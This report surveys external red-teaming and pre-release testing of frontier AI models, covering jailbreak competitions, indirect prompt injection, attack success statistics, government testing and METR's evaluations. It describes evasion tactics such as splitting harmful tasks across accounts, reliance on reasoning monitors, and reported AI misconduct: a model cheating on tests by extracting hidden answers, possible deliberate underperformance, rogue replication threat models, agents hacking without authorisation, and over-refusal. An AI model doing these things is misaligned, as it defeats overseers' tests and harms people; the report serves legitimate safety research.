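# Independent red-teaming and external assessment of AI developers' governance programmes

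## What external assessment is and who carries it out

External assessment is the examination of an AI developer's models, safeguards or practices by people outside the company. Developers are companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The outsiders, called assessors, include government scientists, non-profit staff, consultants and university researchers. Some attack a chatbot to see whether it will reveal information it should withhold. Others measure a new model's capabilities before its public release, or read a company's internal documents and interview its staff.

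### Why a developer's own word is not enough

Developers test their own models too, usually with more staff and computing power than any outsider has, but they also decide what the results mean. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that compete on capability, speed and market position while judging when their own products are too risky to release. This puts their safety staff under pressure to narrow tests or sign off early. People who work closely together also stop voicing doubts, so even a well-intentioned developer would miss things that an outsider might catch.

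Brundage and colleagues cite failures of assessment in other industries. Boeing did too much of its own safety certification for the 737 MAX airliner, with disastrous results. Enron and Wirecard had outside auditors, but the danger there was that auditors earned most of their income from a few large clients. Using an outside assessor therefore solves only part of the problem.

Publishing all the evidence about a model could help people misuse it. A detailed account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen would be useful to that person, and a full description of a filter would help people who want to get round it. Developers also run some systems only inside the company, where the public cannot test them. Most of the evidence therefore stays with insiders, who have a stake in the conclusions, and outsiders without a stake see little of it. The more ambitious forms of external assessment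 give a few outsiders confidential access and let them publish their conclusions, often after redaction, the removal of sensitive information from the assessor's report.

This argument shows that someone other than the developer should do the assessing, but not that their assessments will be reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, considered the science too young for an independent test to certify a system as safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that results are hard to extend beyond the settings tested. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".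 That goes too far, because a test that cannot prove a model safe can still find faults in it. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers addressed before release.

### Red-teaming, evaluation, verification and audit

Take a developer that says its chatbot refuses to help anyone build a biological weapon. Outsiders could examine that statement in several ways.

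Red-teaming is an attempt to make a system or process fail in order to find weaknesses before others do. For example, a red team of biologists and people experienced in tricking chatbots would try to get weapons advice from one. They might pose as vaccine researchers, hide the question in a short story, or split it into harmless-looking parts. One success would disprove a claim that the chatbot never gives such advice, but a week of failed attempts would not prove the claim, because another team or more time might succeed.

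An evaluation is a planned test that measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The assessor might write 500 weapons-related requests in advance, send them all to the chatbot, and compare the refusal rate with that of last year's model. The AI Security Institute uses both automated evaluations and expert red-teaming. It says automated tests cover many areas with little effort but do not mirror real use, while red-teaming goes deeper into fewer areas. Its experts usually test each scenario only once.

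Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. If a developer has published a refusal rate of 99%, a verifier would ask for the logs, confirm that the tested version is the one customers use, and perhaps rerun the test.

An audit combines verification with a judgement of the company's systems and practices against a standard, and it uses non-public information. Here the auditor would check whether 99% meets the limit the company set for itself, who approved the release, and whether the filter runs in the version sold to businesses. The standard matters because a true claim can be worthless. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company that says only that it thought about safety before releasing its system, a claim that would pass if the assessor checked only whether it was true.

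People in the field use these words loosely, "red-teaming" most of all. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls its meaning "fuzzy". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "red-teaming" for stress-testing safeguards and "subject-matter expert probing" for sessions in which biologists try their own scenarios on a model that never refuses. The AI Security Institute would call much the same session expert red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes red-teaming from penetration testing, in which security experts look for holes in a computer system. It describes a red team as working from a model of the adversary and mapping where the system is open to attack.

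Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue for a much wider definition of red-teaming. They treat it as an exercise in critical thinking that should cover a company's plans, incentives and governance, and they criticise AI companies for reducing it to a search for flaws in finished models. Under their definition, a developer also has to let the red team question whether a product should exist.

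### The model, its safeguards and the company

An assessor can examine a model, the safeguards around it, or the company's governance programme. A good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

When assessors examine a model, they test what it can do and how it tends to behave. To find out whether it understands enough biology to be dangerous, they need a version with its refusals removed. OpenAI has given such versions to outside testers in biology and cybersecurity. The results also depend on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability. Better prompts, extra training or software tools can all raise a score, so weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

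Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its answers, or monitoring accounts for suspicious use. Assessors have to test some of these under the same conditions as an ordinary customer. For example, an attacker can split a harmful task across several accounts so that each piece looks innocent, and only monitoring across accounts would detect it. Brundage and colleagues point out that giving the assessor special treatment would spoil a test of such monitoring. To test the model itself, by contrast, assessors want unrestricted use and no limit on the number of questions.

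The governance programme consists of the policies, roles, decision procedures and records by which a developer manages the risks of its AI. Assessors examine it through minutes, emails and interviews. Outsiders have assessed this part least. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading AI company's safety culture. They call it an "abstraction error" to treat a test of one component as an assessment of the whole organisation.

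Governance assessors usually begin with the developer's own documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. NPR found that these reports can give little detail on how the developer reached its results. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose and why it considers that risk acceptable. Anthropic wrote an early one on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models.

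Assessors can have different levels of access to the model itself. Black-box access means seeing only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals and records, such as the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. White-box access lets the assessor see everything in the model, including its weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Most assessors had only black-box access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. They list training data, source code and company documents separately, which is sensible because an assessor could have access to the weights but not to company documents such as board minutes.

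### Who the assessors are

Two government institutes do much of the official testing. The UK AI Security Institute began building its team in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Government assessors can draw on national-security knowledge that private groups lack. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the companies, and they prefer private auditors under public supervision. Several of them work for assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the matter.

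The best-known private assessors are non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology, for instance with a set of virology questions. Transluce is a research group whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors.

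Among commercial firms, Irregular tests how well AI models can hack, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well safeguards hold up under attack. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture, a consultancy far larger than these firms, to supply embedded assessors, who work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

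Academics mostly study products that anyone can use. They and campaign groups were auditing algorithms before most of the specialist organisations existed. Rival developers sometimes act as assessors too, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Rivals are external to the company they assess, but they have a commercial interest in the result.

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues put the specialist staff of the non-profits and government institutes at probably a few hundred. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, concluded that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess.

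### From war games to a public demand

Red-teaming is much older than AI. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the American military set up units to argue against prevailing opinion, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to do this. Military red-teaming tests decisions, so it is closer to an assessment of a governance programme than most AI red-teaming is.

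In computer security, "tiger teams" were breaking into US government computers by the 1970s to expose their weaknesses, and they nearly always got in. The National Security Agency formed red teams in the 1980s. The US standards agency NIST now defines a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack" (quoted in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks*, 2025).

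*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed the same treatment for AI, but the idea remained a specialist interest until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI gave outside groups early versions of GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. Seven companies made safety commitments to the White House that July. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise held until then. Eight more companies joined the White House commitments in September, promising to have independent experts test their systems before launch, as ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Commit to White House's Responsible AI Development Efforts* (2023) reported. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. All of these promises were voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues judge that companies have kept such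 promises unevenly.

The Trump administration at first wanted as little regulation as possible. Its position shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June the president signed an order asking developers to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

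By autumn, there was public demand for outside assessment, which Eastland attributes to hacks by OpenAI agents acting without authorisation, including one against an Australian government website, and to warnings from former employees of AI companies that the technology could threaten humanity. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for embedded assessors to be "meaningfully independent", as AFP reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In a poll described in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a vast majority favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September and have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, although Stan (2026), in *White House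 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no binding deadline to finish.

### The forms of assessment in order of access

The forms of assessment differ in how much of the company's affairs the assessor sees, and the following sections take them roughly from least to most. Red-teamers who attack a public chatbot may know nothing about the company behind it. Assessors who test a model before release have more access, but they usually learn little about how the company makes decisions. People who check developers' transparency reports or score governance programmes from public evidence come next, although they are exceptions to the order because they study the company itself without special access. Reviewers of a developer's own risk assessment read confidential material, and embedded assessors see the most. The later sections cover matters common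 to every form: the design of an assessment and its assurance level (a stated degree of confidence that its conclusion is right), the assessor's independence, the developer's response, the law, and the overall strength of the evidence.

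## Red-teaming by outsiders

Outside red-teamers mostly look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests with little or no change. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a jailbreak that worked only once would be of little use to an attacker.

### One exercise from start to finish

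In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and act for the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how outsiders attacked the agent's protections against biological misuse.

The work began with a threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how. OpenAI and outside biosecurity experts considered two attackers: a novice trying to produce a known biological threat, and an expert trying to produce or modify one. They broke the process into steps and identified the ones that an attacker could not skip and that AI would help with most. They expected a real attacker to question the model for weeks or months, so OpenAI concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

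OpenAI then recruited 16 testers from its network of outside red-teamers. All of them had doctorates relevant to biosafety and had taken part in earlier exercises. Someone without that background might not recognise a dangerous answer.

The testers used a pre-release version of the customer website, with the model's refusal training and early versions of the filters in place. Each tester picked a scoring guide for one dangerous task and tried to produce conversations that scored as high as possible. This resembles what the AI Security Institute calls scenario-based probing, in which testers follow preset steps. In goal-based probing, testers receive only an aim and find their own way to it.

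Testers sent in whole conversations, each with a completed scoring guide. Developers need full records because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and a summary may not be enough to reproduce the problem. OpenAI received 179 submissions. The testers thought 110 showed unsafe behaviour and considered the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 where the model was too cautious with harmless questions.

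After grading, only 16 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. The number may have fallen so far because the testers reported anything doubtful or because the thresholds were high, but nobody outside the company can tell which without seeing the thresholds. Before release, OpenAI either changed the product to address each of the 16 or decided, after a manual review, that its rules allowed the content.

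Red-teamers have to attack again after the fixes, because a patch may block only the example that prompted it. The UK AI Security Institute did this over four rounds, starting with an older model and earlier safeguards. It found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further tests.

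Retesting does not always happen in time. When the institute tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the fix, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

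### Who attacks, and for what reward

Outsiders red-team AI systems in four main formats, and the format affects what they find.

| Format | Who takes part | Reward | Typical findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned experts | Specialists and firms that the developer selects | A fee, whatever the result | Dangerous answers that take expertise to recognise, and weak layers in a safeguard |
| Competitions and bug bounties | Anyone, or anyone whose application succeeds | Prizes for successful attacks | Large numbers of varied attacks, some of which work on several companies' models |
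| Government testing | Staff of public institutes | A public salary | Complex attacks that take long work and deep access |
| Uninvited researchers | Customers, academics and security firms | Often only publicity, sometimes a bounty | Flaws in products already on sale |

OpenAI had both commissioned firms and individual experts red-team ChatGPT Agent. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, spent 40 hours on it over two weeks and found three partial weaknesses, which got past some but not all layers of protection. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, so a failure in that monitoring could undermine much of the defence. A year later, four private organisations had more than a month to attack GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says they could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks conversations and see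 immediately how the filters had labelled each message. OpenAI reported that it had mitigated all their findings before launch, but did not say how many there were.

Competitions involve far more people. Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 simulated workplaces in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, had rules to follow. In one, participants tried to make an agent with access to medical records disclose another patient's file. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymised models. AI judges graded the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants induced every type of misbehaviour in every model. The prizes came to $171,800,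 or less than $3 per successful attack.

A later competition concentrated on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successful attacks by 464 people against 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and gave the user no sign of it in its final message. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a real attacker often would not have. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results. The number of successes is therefore a poor measure of how often such attacks happen outside a competition, but attacks did succeed against all 13 models.

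Gray Swan has since made the competition a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, and describes a three-week public bug bounty on agents in the form customers use. A bug bounty pays for valid reports of flaws. OpenAI set up a bug bounty for ChatGPT Agent, open to selected researchers, who must get through several steps with a single jailbreak strategy and receive no payment for a lucky answer to one question.

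### What government testers found

The UK institute started attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their protections, the internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the monitors. OpenAI also switched off account bans for them and sometimes disabled one safeguard so they could study another. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI changed the system between rounds of attack.

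The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and others to further training of the classifiers, the small models that flag dangerous content. By the end of the testing, an attack on the full system required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. OpenAI and the institute inferred that a real attacker would probably lose their account before they had a working attack.

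CAISI, the American institute, worked on the security of ChatGPT Agent. It had early access but appears to have found the two main flaws after the product's release. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent was using and impersonate users on websites they had logged in to. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of other protections, but its staff then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

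Both institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes weaknesses that the institutes found before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a more general weakness, so Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards. Anthropic also found that bug bounties and government specialists complemented each other, because the bounties brought in many varied reports while the specialists found subtler problems.

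Most of the public detail about these fixes comes from the companies. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic made security improvements because of the work, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the specifics.

Xander Davies, of the UK institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, an increase that UKTN (2025) puts at roughly 40-fold. Progress was uneven. Davies found that biological safeguards took about 5 hours to break, while protections against other harmful content took 10 minutes. The institute still broke every system it tested. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had examined.

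### Researchers without an invitation

Anyone with an account can look for flaws in a released product. TechIntelPro reported that Aurascape, which sells AI security products, had found a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode and that OpenAI then fixed it. The report quotes Aurascape's head of marketing, so it is weak evidence of how serious the flaw was.

These researchers take risks that commissioned testers do not. OpenAI's usage policies forbid users from bypassing its protections, so a researcher who looks for a jailbreak without permission breaks the rules. The company may also be unable to tell the researcher from a criminal. During the ChatGPT Agent exercise, OpenAI sent two days of its testers' activity through its normal enforcement process, and staff reviewed and banned the accounts. That was a good result for the safeguard, but an independent researcher in the same position would have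 lost access.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed three measures that borrow heavily from computer security, where companies have long accepted reports from outsiders. The first was a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules of conduct for the researchers who use it. The form would record details such as the system's version and how to reproduce the problem, so that a company could sort reports quickly. Second, developers would run disclosure programmes covering a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules, a protection known as a safe harbour. Third, a shared system would pass reports to every company and public body that a flaw might affect.

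The competitions have strengthened the case for sharing reports. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so a flaw reported to one company may well exist in another's models. Under their arrangement, each participating developer received only the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, while the British and American institutes received everything. The institutes can therefore see which weaknesses the companies share, but a company cannot see attacks that worked only on a rival's closed model.

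Bug bounties are narrower than what Longpre and colleagues proposed. OpenAI's programme for ChatGPT Agent is open only to researchers the company has invited or approved, and it covers only universal jailbreaks of the biological safeguards. Someone who finds that the agent leaks private data would have to report it elsewhere.

A safe harbour that was too broad could let criminals claim to be researchers and careless researchers escape responsibility for damage. Brundage and colleagues recommend that both governments and developers provide targeted protection for research and auditing done in good faith, on condition that auditors follow established good practice. Legal protection would not be enough by itself, because a researcher whose account has been banned cannot finish the work. Developers would also have to exempt registered researchers from bans, as OpenAI did for the UK institute.

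### What an attack success rate means

Red-teamers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. An attacker can usually try more than once, so a system with a low rate may still be unsafe.

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, regardless of the results of the others. The chance that 10 attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the attacker has about a 40% chance of at least one success. With 100 attempts, that chance rises to about 99%. For a success rate p and n attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

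A long run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1% (the 95% upper bound), because at that rate 300 straight failures would happen about one time in twenty. An attacker with a 1% success rate would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts.

Real attackers' attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each refusal and change their approach. Their fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than their first, in which case the formula understates the danger. The bound from 300 failures also covers only attacks like those in the test, not methods invented later. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapted to particular defences have easily beaten some whose reported attack success rate was 0%.

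The formula can also err in the other direction. If a model always complies with 5 of 100 forbidden requests and never with the other 95, its average compliance rate is 5%, but repeating a request never changes the result. A developer needs to know which of these situations it is in, and can't tell from the average alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a more informative measure for one of its internal tests. It reports results for different numbers of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. The results show how quickly protection weakens as an attacker keeps trying.

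### Why rates from different exercises do not compare

The 2025 competition produced about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of 3.4%. Its organisers report an average of 12.7% because they divided by user sessions instead of attempts. In the later competition, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, as did 12.8% of the attacks that participants chose to submit for judging. The 12.7% and 12.8% figures are not comparable, because the first is calculated per session and the second per submission. The contests also used different models, scenarios and definitions of success, so their results cannot show whether agents became safer in between.

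*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in published research. In one study, a new method of attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%, but the new method had 392 tries at each request and the older one had a single try. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The study therefore did not show that the new method was better.

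Researchers usually have an AI model judge whether an answer is harmful, and this can also distort a comparison because the judge may make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. It mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones more often on one system and misses more harmful answers on the other. The measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%, although the systems are equally safe.

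A test also needs requests that a model ought to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from one widely cited study. Answering only one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on such a list mostly shows that the model answers ordinary questions.

Comparisons are fairer if one team attacks every model in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while it jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A cost is easier to interpret than a percentage because readers can compare it with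 what a criminal group might spend.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol and the UK institute's findings can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, but it could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the filters' labels, which an ordinary attacker cannot. OpenAI had also worked to block the institute's specific attacks before releasing the model.

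### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues asked in 2024 whether red-teaming was a solution or "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them. They found that companies used the term for exercises that differed in their testers, the access testers had, and their aims, which were often vague. They also found no agreed rules for publishing the results or acting on them. They thought red-teaming was useful, but that presenting it as the answer to every risk came close to theatre.

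Some of that criticism is out of date, because some exercises have changed the product and so are not theatre. The ChatGPT Agent exercise had a written threat model, a stated number of testers and a grading procedure, and it led to changes before release. The UK institute's attacks led to OpenAI's safeguards becoming harder to beat, and one of the government teams' discoveries led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards.

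The charge is stronger when a company presents an exercise as evidence that a product is safe. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and reduced the success rate of its best attack from 10% to 0%. The UK institute's testers still found other universal jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI worked to block each one, released the model, and reported that the institute expected further testing to reveal similar attacks.

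OpenAI argues that some jailbreaks probably exist for every model, and that the practical aim is to make them hard to find and to catch the people looking for them. This is a reasonable aim, but red-teamers who work with account bans switched off test only how hard jailbreaks are to find. The two-day trial in 2025, in which staff banned the testers, is evidence that OpenAI can catch people looking for jailbreaks, although it put every active tester in the queue for human review. A patient attacker who spread the work over months and several accounts would be harder to catch.

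The testing of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows why a red-teaming exercise that finds nothing needs careful interpretation. Four private organisations attacked the model's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock behaviour that the policy forbids while leaving the model able to do the task well. OpenAI, searching with access to the model's reasoning and the internal policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and took steps against them. The private testers had less access, which may help to explain the difference.

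## Testing models before release

Red-teamers look for ways past a model's protections, while assessors who test a model before release more often want to know what it could do if those protections failed, or if it pursued aims nobody had given it. These assessors usually have days or weeks for the work, and they depend on the developer for the model and for much of the information they need to interpret the results.

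### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

On 10 July 2025, OpenAI gave METR its first checkpoint of GPT-5, a saved copy of the model that might still change. METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

METR examined whether people could lose control of GPT-5 or its near successors. It considered whether such models could speed up AI research more than tenfold, sabotage work inside OpenAI, or carry out "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires the money and computers it needs to run and keeps them despite attempts to shut it down.

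METR's main measurement was the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR first estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do them. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve can be written as P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The task length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was 26 minutes.

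Such a score means little if the model underperformed on purpose, so METR also needed to see how GPT-5 reasoned. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says that greater access than usual and better methods made the evaluation more meaningful than METR's evaluations of past models.

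OpenAI also answered a written "assurance checklist" about the model's expected abilities, its training, and the best ways to draw out its performance. METR redacted some of the details for GPT-5, but it summarised OpenAI's answers for a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said it had not suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically and knew of no evidence against METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, so its conclusion could be wrong if OpenAI was mistaken about its own training.

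METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a serious risk through automated AI research or rogue replication, and that the same was true of further improvements no larger than the step from OpenAI's earlier o3 model to GPT-5. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR's Lucas Sato said the redactions covered details of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about the interim report of 1 August. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions.

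Testing a model before public release may be too late for the dangers METR was studying, because a model could sabotage its developer before any customer had used it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected the growth of time horizons six months ahead, using a near-worst case and allowing for OpenAI having similar models in internal use 60 days before release. This gave an upper estimate of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR considered too low for either automated research or rogue replication. METR later put GPT-5.4 at about 6 hours, well below that estimate. The forecast assumed there would be no sudden breakthrough, but METR could not rule one out.

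### From the tester's report to the system card

In the last step, the developer writes its own account of the test. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows testers its summaries so they can check the facts, but has the final say over what goes into a system card.

In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. It considered none of these figures reliable, but judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model could not fully automate AI research.

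In a paragraph of the system card, OpenAI linked to METR's report, gave its main conclusion and acknowledged that cheating had made the measurement unreliable. OpenAI left out all three estimates and METR's warning that later models with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. It added its own explanation, that training the model to be persistent may have led it to break the rules of the test. Someone who read only the system card would have had an accurate account of METR's conclusion but would not have known how uncertain the evidence was.

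### How long testers get

The table gives published testing times for releases from 2025 and early 2026. miclchen compiled them with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results. Many developers publish no testing times, so the figures may not be typical. The last two rows come from ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*.

| Release | Tester | Time for testing |
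|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks (METR's figure) or 15 days (OpenAI's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than 1 week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
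| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | No access before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Reportedly no access before release |

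The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. None of the tests in the table lasted that long, although METR first had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. Testing times have stayed short since then, though they have not fallen steadily.

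The time actually available for testing can be shorter still. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November, which OpenAI told METR on 11 November was final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. Most of the results in the final report therefore come from the last days of a two-week engagement, after the warning.

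Testers have so little time before a release that they mostly run tests they already have. Apollo received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the model's release. It declined to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it wanted would have taken too long. METR managed to examine only 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the reasoning visible, and could not compare different sets of tools on exactly the same tasks.

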